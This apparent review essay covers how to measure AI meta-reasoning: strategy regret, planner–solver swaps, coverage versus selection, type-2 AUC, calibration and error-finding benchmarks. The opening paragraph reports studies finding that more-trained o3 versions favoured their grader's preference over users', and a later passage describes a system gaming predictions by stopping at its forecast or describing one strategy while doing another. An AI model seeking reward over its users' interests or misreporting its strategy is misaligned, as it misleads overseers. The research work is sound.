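Two studies looked for reward-seeking itself and got different results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with versions published from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compare a model after more and less training, so neither shows what happens when the training becomes more varied. Olmo's training also differs from o3's in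 too many ways for the second result to overturn the first.

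## Tests that separate the choice of strategy from its execution

Before anyone can conclude that training has taught a model to choose better strategies, they need to distinguish better choices from better execution. A final score can't do this. Suppose there are two planners, which choose the strategy, and two solvers, which carry it out. The four combinations succeed at these rates:

| | Solver 1 | Solver 2 |
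|---|---|---|
| Planner 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Planner 2 | 55% | 35% |

Planner 1 scores 15 points higher than planner 2 with either solver. But comparing only planner 2 with solver 1 (55%) and planner 1 with solver 2 (50%) could make planner 2 seem better, because solver 1 adds 20 points.

The same problem arises within a single model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats an answer as the result of two steps, in which a model picks a strategy *z* for a problem *x* and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

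*π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *π*(*z* | *x*) *π*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

A model that always picks a workable strategy but carries it out correctly only 60% of the time scores 60%. A model that picks a workable strategy 60% of the time and always carries it out correctly also scores 60%, if the other strategies always fail. The first model needs to get better at execution and the second at choosing strategies.

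*Strategy regret* measures the choice. It is the gap between the result of the chosen strategy and that of the best available one, with the same solver. If *V*(*s*, *x*) is the solver's success rate on problem *x* with strategy *s*, the regret is

max<sub>*s*′</sub> *V*(*s*′, *x*) − *V*(*s*, *x*).

If the best strategy would reach 80% with solver 1, planner 1's regret is 10 points and planner 2's is 25. That 80% is specific to solver 1. If no strategy gets solver 2 above 50%, planner 1 has no regret with solver 2, even though it scores 20 points lower than with solver 1.

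A planner's regret also depends on what counts as the best available strategy. Suppose half the problems in a test are algebra and half are geometry. One strategy solves all the algebra problems and none of the geometry problems, and another does the reverse. A planner that always picks the algebra strategy scores 50%. Its regret is zero compared with the best single strategy, but 50 points compared with the best strategy for each problem.

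Chance can make a planner appear to have regret when it has none. If five strategies each succeed half the time, and a researcher tries each one ten times, the best of them will appear to succeed about 68% of the time on average. Any planner will then seem to have a regret of about 18 points. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of runs to identify the best strategy and another to measure its success rate.

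*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) further divides regret into the part that comes from inaccurate beliefs and the part that comes from choosing badly given those beliefs. In one set of tests, more reasoning lowered the total regret of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 0.042 to 0.005. Regret from bad choices fell from 0.035 to zero, while regret from inaccurate beliefs hardly changed, from 0.007 to 0.005. A similar analysis could show whether a planner misjudges the strategies or judges them correctly and still picks the wrong one.

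### Prioritizing a to-do list

Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposes five tests for question trees, including fact-checking and early exercises from a mathematics textbook. It singles out one of the five, prioritizing a to-do list, as a test of reasoning about cognitive strategies. The question in that test is "What should I work on next?"

This question can be about a user's list of chores or about a system's own reasoning as it solves a problem. The second version came up constantly in Ought's software, which had to choose which workspace to show each participant. Ought first planned to have human managers make these choices, but this was harder than it expected, so it switched to an automatic scheduler. In the long run, it wanted to make these choices within the question tree, by having it answer questions such as "Which workspace should we show next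 to user #312?" Ought regarded this as a representative case of meta-reasoning, but it had not published its notes on the subject.

The to-do task tests whether a system can learn what matters to someone from a few follow-up questions, compare very different tasks, and give better advice when it has a larger budget. It doesn't separate choosing a strategy from executing it, because prioritizing the user's chores is an object-level problem. Suppose the user has a tax return due tomorrow, a birthday card to write and a shelf to put up. One system always sorts by deadline and recommends the tax return without considering any other approach. Another uses all its follow-up questions on the birthday card, then recommends the tax return anyway. Both systems give the right answer without showing good judgment about how to reason. Ought also noted that every task on its list exercises all five abilities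 it wanted to test, at least to some extent.

A better test would score the follow-up questions as well as the advice. Researchers could write the user's answers in advance, work out which questions would be most informative, and compare those questions with the ones the system asked.

Ought does not seem to have published results for the to-do task. By 2019, when it published *What we do and why*, its experiments were about delegating open-ended work to experts and evaluating what they produced. Ought also lists later reports, including one on evaluating arguments step by step and one on forecasting.

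### Swapping planners and solvers

The most direct way to separate the levels is to fill in a table like the one above with results from real systems. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had one language model divide a question into at most three sub-questions without answering them. Another model then answered the sub-questions and the original question. They used three planners: GPT-3.5, a much smaller open model called Vicuna, and a copy of Vicuna trained on GPT-3.5's sub-questions, using only examples for which GPT-3.5 had reached the right answer. The table below gives scores on grade-school mathematics problems and on questions about a passage of text.

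| Planner | Math, Vicuna solves | Math, GPT-3.5 solves | Math, GPT-4 solves | Reading, Vicuna solves | Reading, GPT-3.5 solves | Reading, GPT-4 solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 29.5 | 57.0 | 88.5 | 26.6 | 47.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 90.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Vicuna, trained to plan | 31.5 | 66.5 | 91.5 | 33.4 | 61.9 | 81.0 |

The solver matters far more than the planner here. GPT-4 with the worst plans beats GPT-3.5 with the best ones, so ranking by final score would mostly rank the solvers. Which planner is better also depends on the solver. When GPT-3.5 solves the problems, its own plans are clearly better than the untrained Vicuna's. But Vicuna's plans do slightly better when Vicuna solves the mathematics problems or GPT-4 answers the reading questions. Those two differences are under two points and could be due to chance.

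In Wu and colleagues' table, replacing the untrained Vicuna planner with the trained one helped GPT-3.5, the solver of middle strength, the most on both tests, by 9.5 and 14.6 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that weaker solvers gain more from a better planner. Perhaps Vicuna makes too many mistakes as a solver to benefit much from a good plan, while GPT-4 can usually manage with a poor one.

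The study also found that planning and solving can change separately. The copy of Vicuna that had learned to plan became much worse at solving. It scored 6.0% on the mathematics problems when it answered the sub-questions itself, while the original model scored 28.4% with the same sub-questions. Some of this drop may be because training taught it to write questions instead of answers. Planning also carried over to new subjects better than solving did. A planner trained on the reading questions did almost as well as GPT-3.5 at dividing mathematics problems (63.2% compared with 65.1%, with GPT-3.5 solving). A solver trained on the reading questions scored 11.3% in mathematics.

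A newer benchmark, *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same design for strategies that cover a whole type of problem. One model wrote a general strategy from three solved examples of a task, and a second model applied it to new questions. All the models were from the Qwen3 family, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

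| Size of the model that wrote the strategy | 1.7B model applies it | 4B model applies it | 8B model applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.5 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| 4B | 13.3 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| 8B | 14.6 | 20.9 | 17.7 |
| 14B | 13.2 | 20.8 | 16.7 |

Changing which model wrote the strategies made a difference of less than three points in each column. The largest model wrote the least repetitive strategies, but they were no more useful than those of the 8-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model also applied every set of strategies better than the 8-billion-parameter model did, which would be hard to explain if execution depended only on general ability.

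Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error. A wrong answer may mean that the strategy was wrong or that the second model misunderstood it. Swapping shows which combinations work, but not why a particular one failed.

Planners and solvers can also do each other's work. A planner might solve most of the problem and put the result in its plan, which would make it look very good at choosing strategies. Limiting what a plan may contain would help with this. A strong solver might succeed despite a bad plan, as the Conductor's workers could. Researchers could check for this by giving the solver a deliberately bad plan and seeing whether its score falls.

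### Who has to carry out the strategy

The deepest difficulty with any of these tests is that the best strategy, like the best way to divide a problem, depends on who will use it. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, define the value of a strategy as

*U*(*s* | *x*; *m*, *π*) = P(success | *x*, *s*, *m*, *π*),

where *m* is the model that carries out strategy *s* on problem *x*, and *π* here stands for the fixed conditions of the test, such as the prompt.

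Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 difficult mathematics problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model. They extracted the strategies from each solution, usually three to five, and sorted them into 30 types, such as symmetry or case analysis. They then gave each strategy by itself to two small reasoning models and measured how often the models solved the problem.

Strategies that appeared often in successful solutions did not necessarily help the models. Advice to split a problem into cases or set up coordinates tended to work better when it came from a model's solution, while advice to use similar triangles or prime factors tended to work better when it came from a person's. On one competition problem, the target model failed when given only a person's strategy or only a model's, but succeeded when given both.

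An expert who reads two plans and picks the more elegant one may therefore be judging which plan would suit the expert. The reliable way to find out which suits the model is to have the model try both. Liang and colleagues estimated each strategy's value from repeated attempts as

(1 + number of successes) / (2 + number of attempts),

which keeps a few lucky attempts from looking like certainty. Three successes in three attempts give an estimate of 80%. They then trained a system to predict these values for new problems and offer the model up to five strategies. This raised the scores of GPT-4.1 and o3-mini by roughly 4 to 13 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, or about one to four problems.

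A strategy can help or hurt the same model, depending on the conditions. In Tan and colleagues' tests on numerical tasks, a written strategy lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 15.9% when it replaced the examples and the model wasn't prompted to reason step by step. With such a prompt, adding the strategy raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.6%. Researchers who tested only the first condition would have concluded that the strategies were harmful.

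So testing planners with only one solver can't show which planner is better in general. If one planner has less regret with many different solvers, as planner 1 might in the first table, that is good evidence that it chooses better. If the ranking changes with the solver, researchers can only sensibly ask which planner suits which solver, and answering that takes many runs. *Strategist* (2026) tests 18 baseline methods in six model settings, or 108 combinations for each benchmark. It extracts the final answers in the same way for every method, so that differences in scoring aren't mistaken for differences in strategy.

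### Supplying the plan

Another design removes the choice of strategy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models everything they needed to know and told them exactly what to do, so any mistake had to be one of execution.

The model had to keep a running total. It received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to the total. If *apple* is 17, *stone* is −40 and the total so far is 30, the correct reply to *apple* is 47 and the correct reply to *stone* in the next turn is 7.

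Execution was hard even though the task required no planning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Someone who saw only the wrong totals might have mistaken these execution errors for poor planning.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is about

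*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when *p* is 0.999. A small improvement in each step can therefore look like a big improvement in the ability to handle long problems, even if the model plans no better.

In the experiment, accuracy fell as the turns went on, so *p* was not constant. One reason was the models' earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes at turn 100 than they did with an error-free record. Larger models handled a long record better but were still affected by errors in it. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were not affected by the errors.

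Reasoning first also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The large models that answered immediately could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among the reasoning models available in 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. They all had the same plan, so these differences come from execution.

This design measures strategy choice only indirectly, by comparing a model's results with and without a supplied plan. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems by itself and 65% with a supplied plan. Its regret is 25 points only if that plan is the best one for it. If another plan would raise its score to 75%, its regret is 35 points. The supplied plan may also reveal part of the answer. For example, a model told to look up the son's wife learns that there is a son and that he is married.

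Sinha and colleagues also point out that realistic tasks often have several correct plans, so a model can ignore the plan it was given and still get the right answer. This is unlikely in their own task, because using any words other than those in the plan would almost certainly produce the wrong total. A correct total is therefore strong evidence that the model followed the plan, but the task is unlike most problems where the choice of strategy matters.

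### Tasks with a known best strategy

If researchers can calculate which strategy is best, they can score the choice directly. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) did this with two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbors that are out of order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones.

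They began by measuring how fast people carry out each method. One group of 100 people sorted lists by cocktail sort and another group of 100 by merge sort, following instructions step by step. From the results, the researchers estimated the average time in seconds:

*T*<sub>cocktail</sub> = 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves,

*T*<sub>merge</sub> = 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves.

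Suppose a list has 32 numbers in reverse order. Cocktail sort needs 496 comparisons and as many swaps, which would take a person about 268 seconds. Merge sort needs 80 comparisons and 160 moves, which would take about 185 seconds. If the list is already nearly sorted, cocktail sort might need only 61 comparisons and 5 swaps, or about 33 seconds, while merge sort would still take about 185. Counting operations without timing people would not show that a comparison takes nearly six times as long in merge sort as in cocktail sort.

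In the main experiment, another 100 people practiced both methods and then chose between them. They sorted in a separate stage. During practice, the software blocked wrong steps. A person who sorted slowly could therefore still show good judgment about which method to use.

People quickly learned to match the method to the list. This counts against two older theories in which people learn a single number for each strategy, such as its average reward, because they couldn't use that number to choose one method for a short list and the other for a long one. It supports the account that *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) developed further, in which people learn to use visible features of a problem, such as a list's length, to predict how well and how quickly each strategy will work. They then choose the strategy with the highest value of computation.

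Lieder and colleagues also tested a program that chooses in this way among seven sorting methods. Counting the time it spent choosing, it reached 88% of the highest possible sorting speed. None of nine versions of the older theories reached more than 30%. In another test, they compared the program with a rule that chooses among three methods by considering only the length of the list. The rule took 102.5 seconds to sort a large collection of lists, while the program took 47.9 seconds with the same three methods because it also considered how nearly sorted each list was.

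Callaway and colleagues applied the same principle to decisions about when to stop thinking. In one of their tasks, the system must predict which of two outcomes is more likely. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, it can request pieces of evidence, each of which lowers its score. The task is small enough to calculate the best decision after any combination of evidence. If each piece lowers the score by 0.1 and the system starts out knowing nothing, it should request one piece and then answer. It will be wrong a third of the time, even though stopping was the best decision. A score based only on correct predictions would favor a system that kept requesting evidence after the expected benefit no longer justified the deduction.

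Callaway and colleagues' method learned a policy that came within about 5% of the best possible score at costs from 0.001 to 0.1. Correa and colleagues' study of how people divide tasks also compared choices with a calculated standard.

Some researchers identify a language model's strategy separately from whether its answer is correct. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses six kinds of problem, including sorting, pathfinding and addition, that have known solution methods. Software can check each written solution and match it to a method. A researcher still has to work out which strategy the model should have used.

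Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tried to study both the choice of strategy and its execution. The models they tested had to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome, given a list of trials and the logical rule connecting them to the outcome. A model could test every pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. Models mostly tested pairs when there were very few variables, and increasingly used elimination as the number of variables grew. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

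In this study, models trained to reason at length and ordinary models shifted strategy in similar ways as the problems grew. But with the "exclusive or" rule, under which the outcome occurs when exactly one of the two variables is on, the ordinary models became less accurate while the reasoning models stayed close to perfect.

Models also used elimination less often with the "exclusive or" rule. Hu and colleagues consider this rational because they think each trial rules out fewer pairs of variables, but they did not calculate this, and it is probably wrong. If each variable is on half the time, an unrelated pair fits an "exclusive or" trial by chance 50% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an "and" trial, in which the outcome occurs only when both variables are on. The "exclusive or" trials therefore rule out more pairs. The models may still have chosen well, because with "and," one trial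 in which the outcome occurs eliminates every variable that was off, which is much easier to keep track of than a list of pairs. To find out, researchers would need to make the same model use each strategy and measure its tokens and errors. Lieder and colleagues ran a similar comparison with people.

This design's main weakness is that it works only for problems people already understand very well, not for open questions such as "What approach should we take?" The best choice also depends on who carries it out. Lieder and colleagues calculated it using other people's average times, so someone who was unusually fast at merge sort might have been right to choose it even when the formula gave cocktail sort as the best choice.

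### Asking for the strategy in advance

The last design can be used on problems with no known best strategy. Before starting work, the system outputs its plan, along with estimates of the resources it will use and its chance of success. Researchers then let it work and compare the predictions with the results. The system can't revise its account of the strategy once the results are in.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tests whether agents that write software can predict how many tokens they will use on a task before starting it. All the models found this difficult, and they consistently underestimated both how much text they would read and how much they would write. The paper also counts the tokens used to make the prediction, since an estimate is of little use if it takes almost as much work as the task.

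It measures accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual token use. This shows whether an agent can tell which tasks use more tokens, but not whether its numbers are right. If three tasks take 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, and the agent predicts exactly half of each, the correlation is perfect. That agent could rank strategies by token use, but if it set its budgets from its predictions, it would run out of tokens halfway through every task. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of the errors too.

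Even a very good planner can't predict precisely how many tokens a single run will use. According to *TokenCast* (2026), token use can differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, because the agent's behavior depends on what it finds along the way. One run is therefore a poor test of a prediction. It is fairer to ask the planner for a range, such as one that should contain the actual figure 80% of the time, and check over many runs whether it does.

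Good predictions and good choices are also different things. Suppose a system predicts that approach A will succeed 80% of the time and approach B 60% of the time, so it chooses A. Researchers then try each approach many times with the same solver:

| Actual success of A | Actual success of B | Average error of the predictions | Regret from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0 |
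| 68% | 72% | 12 points | 4 points |

In the first case the system is far too confident about both approaches but still makes the right choice. In the second its predictions are more accurate, but it chooses the wrong approach. To measure the choice, researchers have to run both the approach the system chose and the one it rejected.

A system can also make its predictions look better without choosing better strategies. If it predicts that a task will take 50,000 tokens, it can stop at 50,000 whether or not it has finished. Scoring the quality of the work along with the prediction reduces this problem. A system may also describe a sensible strategy, then do something else. Researchers can't detect this from the prediction and the final answer, so they also have to check the record of the run.

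## Measuring how well a system judges its own work

The record of a run can also show whether a system that failed ever had the right answer. Of the two failed proof runs that Dahal and colleagues describe, only one had stored a correct proof. Researchers can tell such runs apart by grading every candidate answer, not just the one the controller submitted.

### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

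*Coverage* is how often a run produces at least one correct candidate. *Selection* is how often a run that has a correct candidate then submits one. A system can't submit a correct answer it doesn't have, so

success = coverage × selection.

Suppose two systems each attempt 100 problems:

| | Coverage | Selection | Success | Failures without a correct candidate | Failures with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
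| System A | 60% | 90% | 54% | 40 | 6 |
| System B | 75% | 72% | 54% | 25 | 21 |

Perfect selection would raise system A's success rate to only 60%, but system B's to 75%. System A mainly needs better workers or new approaches, while system B would gain a lot from checking its candidates more carefully.

System B isn't necessarily the worse judge, though. It may have found correct answers to the same 60 problems as system A, plus 15 harder ones. If, like system A, it submits correct answers to 54 of those 60, but to none of the harder 15, its selection is 54 out of 75, or 72%. A fair comparison of how well they choose would use only problems for which both found a correct answer.

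A system can also get high coverage by guessing. On a question with four options, a system that tries all four has 100% coverage even if it knows nothing about the subject. Coverage is more informative for proofs, which a system is very unlikely to get right by guessing.

In Dahal and colleagues' comparison, the Meta-Reasoning Agent had higher coverage than direct control in most settings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its coverage was 20 percentage points higher on the proofs and 10 points higher on LongCoT-mini. With Opus 4.8 on LongCoT-mini, there was almost no difference. Dahal and colleagues could not measure coverage on ProgramBench because it has no procedure for grading intermediate versions of a program. On an open research problem, there may be nobody who can grade the candidates.

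### How a run used its calls

Dahal and colleagues draw an *artifact graph* to see how a run reached its answer. Each worker's output is a point, and an arrow from a proof to a critique means the controller gave the proof to the worker who wrote the critique. If another worker repairs the proof using the critique, both have arrows to the repair. The *depth* of an output is the number of arrows on the longest path to it, so here the proof has depth 0, the critique 1 and the repair 2.

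On the proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Meta-Reasoning Agent produced about twice as many outputs as direct control but roughly ten times as many arrows in the graph. Direct control could also have passed earlier work to its workers, but it seldom did. In one ARC-AGI-2 run, direct control produced six independent attempts and four follow-ups, each one step from an original attempt. The graph misses some connections. For example, a coding worker on ProgramBench can read files that another worker changed, but the graph has no arrow for this.

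*Budget use* is the share of the allowed calls that a run makes:

*U* = (controller calls + worker calls) / *B*.

On ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent used between 89% and 101% of its budget, depending on the model. It can go over 100% because the system checks the budget only between cycles and lets workers finish what they have started. Budget use means little without the score, because an agent that stops early with a correct answer has saved a lot of work.

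### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To select well, a system has to tell its correct candidates from its wrong ones. *Type-2 AUC* is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUC<sub>2</sub> = P(*r*<sub>correct</sub> > *r*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(*r*<sub>correct</sub> = *r*<sub>wrong</sub>).

AUC stands for "area under the curve" because the same number can be found by measuring the area under a curve on a graph. Psychologists use "type 2" for judgments about one's own answers and "type 1" for the answers themselves.

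Suppose a system rates its two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6 and its two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.4. That makes four pairs:

| | Wrong answer rated 0.7 | Wrong answer rated 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer rated 0.9 | Right order | Right order |
| Correct answer rated 0.6 | Wrong order | Right order |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the type-2 AUC is 0.75. Random ratings would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ratings would give 1.

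Dahal and colleagues measured this for the confidence that each worker reported in its own output and for the controller's verdict on each candidate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, worker confidence scored 0.55, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. The gap was similarly large for Gemini on ARC-AGI-2, smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and close to zero for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

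The worker and the controller are the same model, so the gap presumably comes from their different roles. The controller reads a finished proof in a fresh context and can compare it with other candidates. Its prompt also warns that workers tend to report high confidence in answers with subtle errors. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters. It also can't show whether the Meta-Reasoning Agent judges candidates better than direct control does, because the direct controller gives no verdicts.

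A high type-2 AUC doesn't guarantee good selection either, because the correct and wrong answers being compared can come from different problems. Suppose a system rates every answer to an easy problem 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.3. If most answers to the easy problem are right and most answers to the hard one are wrong, its type-2 AUC will be high, but its ratings can't help it choose between two answers to the same problem.

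### Choosing among the final candidates

Dahal and colleagues therefore also measure the final choice directly, by comparing it with a random one. The deepest outputs in the artifact graph form the run's *convergence frontier*. If *q* is the share of frontier candidates that are correct, and *ℓ* is 1 for a correct submission and 0 for a wrong one, then

frontier selection gain = average of (*ℓ* − *q*) over runs that contain a correct candidate.

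If the frontier holds three candidates and one is correct, a correct submission gives a gain of 0.67 and a wrong one gives −0.33, so an agent that chose at random would average zero.

On ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini, agents submitted an answer from the frontier in 83% of the runs, and about three-quarters of the runs had more than one candidate there. With GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the Meta-Reasoning Agent gained 11 percentage points over a random choice, compared with 3 for direct control. Its gain was also larger with Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2 and with GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. On LongCoT-mini, the two were about equal with Opus 4.8, and direct control was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

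With the Meta-Reasoning Agent, Gemini's accuracy on LongCoT-mini was 9.2 points higher and its coverage was 10 points higher, so the improvement seems to come from finding more correct answers, not from choosing better among them.

A gain near zero can also be a good sign. If a controller drops every bad attempt early, all the candidates on the frontier may be correct, so a random choice would do as well as a careful one.

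### Ranking and calibration

A system can give all its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones and still badly misjudge how often it is right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a person who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly. She rates each correct answer 90% likely to be right and each wrong answer 80%. Her type-2 AUC is 1, but her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy.

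*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Someone who gets 60% of the questions right and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the type-2 AUC is 0.5.

A controller choosing between two proofs only needs to rank them correctly. If it must also decide whether to submit the better proof now or use 20 more calls on it, it needs an accurate estimate of how likely that proof is to be right. The decision model that Vats tested estimated this poorly, so it would have requested many needless checks.

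A common measure of calibration, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. For the person in Fleming and Lau's example, it is

0.6 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.38.

For the person who always says 60%, it is zero.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 language models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. Most of the models scored well below the people on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. But one of the benchmark's three measures of metacognition is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so a model could get a perfect score on it without being able to identify any of its mistakes. Another is a questionnaire in which the model rates how well various statements describe it, and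 these ratings may have little to do with how well it judges its work.

### Separating judgment from skill at the task

Another weakness of type-2 AUC is that it tends to rise with skill at the task. As Fleming and Lau explain, someone who guesses on every question will get some right by luck but has no way of knowing which ones. A better solver has more information to base confidence on, so it can get a higher type-2 AUC without being better at using that information.

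Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose the task is to say whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. Skill at the task is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who labels 84% of the spoken sentences as spoken, and 16% of the written ones, has a *d*′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

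*Meta-d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. *Metacognitive efficiency* is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. If the person's *d*′ is 2 and her meta-*d*′ is 1.4, her efficiency is 0.7, so 30% of the information behind her answers is missing from her confidence ratings.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. In three tasks, the models classified sentences as positive or negative, as spoken or written, and as intact or with a "the" removed. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings contained much, but not all, of the available information.

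Type-2 AUC, by contrast, mostly followed task skill, with a correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, it ranked two models in the wrong order. Although DeepSeek's efficiency was lower, it had a higher type-2 AUC when judging whether sentences were positive than Mistral had when judging whether they came from speech, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it.

Differences in task skill probably don't explain the gap between Gemini's workers (0.55) and its controller (0.88), because both sets of ratings are about answers from the same runs. They could explain some of the differences between Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Correcting for this would be difficult, since meta-*d*′ is meant for choices between two options, not proofs. A controller's efficiency could also exceed 1, because it can learn more after the worker has answered, for instance by having another worker check the proof.

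### What a model's stated confidence means

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether language models' confidence is informative. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) reports that confidence stated in words had essentially no correlation with accuracy before the models received this training. Training improved the correlation in all 10 models tested, on five datasets. Servajean and Servajean found informative ratings without such training, but they used different tasks and models.

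The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, rather than asking the model to state a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these two methods measure different things, and that models asked to state their confidence are mostly overconfident.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicted its later behavior better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So if a worker reports 90% confidence in a proof, the controller may be learning mostly that the worker would stick with the proof.

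### Finding errors in a given solution

Some benchmarks use "meta-reasoning" to mean finding mistakes in a solution that someone else has written. In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a worked solution to a grade-school mathematics problem and decides whether it is correct. If it isn't, the model finds the first wrong step and explains the error. About half of the test's 2,999 solutions are wrong. One of them calculates the change from $4,000 after buying five phones at $700 each. It subtracts $4,000 from $3,500 instead of the reverse but still gets $500, so its final answer is right although its reasoning isn't.

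The score is a weighted sum of three parts:

MR-Score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × max(0, MCC) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (share of first errors found) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × (share of errors explained).

MCC is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the true ones. It is zero for a model that calls every solution correct. The published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so explaining the error counts most. GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.5, and o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, scored 70.7. *MR-Ben* (2024) extends the approach to 5,975 questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry, logic and programming. The o1 models also did well on these questions, and many others were far behind.

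Later work has run similar tests on newer models, using harder material. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial models with a small open model, before and after the open model was trained to check proofs. ProcessBench and PRMBench require a model to find the first error, while the other two benchmarks only require it to judge the whole solution. Each benchmark is scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a column.

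| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check proofs | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 42.5 | 37.1 | 53.8 |

The commercial models are clearly better at judging difficult proofs. On PRMBench, however, they score within 1.5 points of each other, and the trained small model does about as well. Because these models differ so much in ability, the benchmark's labels or scoring rules may be limiting their scores. Labels are a problem elsewhere too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labeled the steps of their own proofs automatically. When they had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions, it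 judged 13 of them sound.

A system can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 for its verdicts on proofs, but only 64.9 when it also had to locate and explain the errors correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. A controller this lenient would often stop at the first plausible proof.

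These benchmarks measure monitoring, not the choice of strategy. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes monitoring, such as judging one's progress, from control, which includes choosing strategies and allocating effort. It cites Zeng and colleagues' "meta-reasoning" as an example of how loosely researchers use such terms.

Suppose a model is judging solutions to 351 × 5,019. If a solution adds 5,019 to itself 350 times without a mistake, the model gets full credit for marking it correct, even though the method is very poor. If another solution uses the good method of splitting 351 into 300 + 50 + 1 but makes one mistake in the final sum, the model should mark it wrong.

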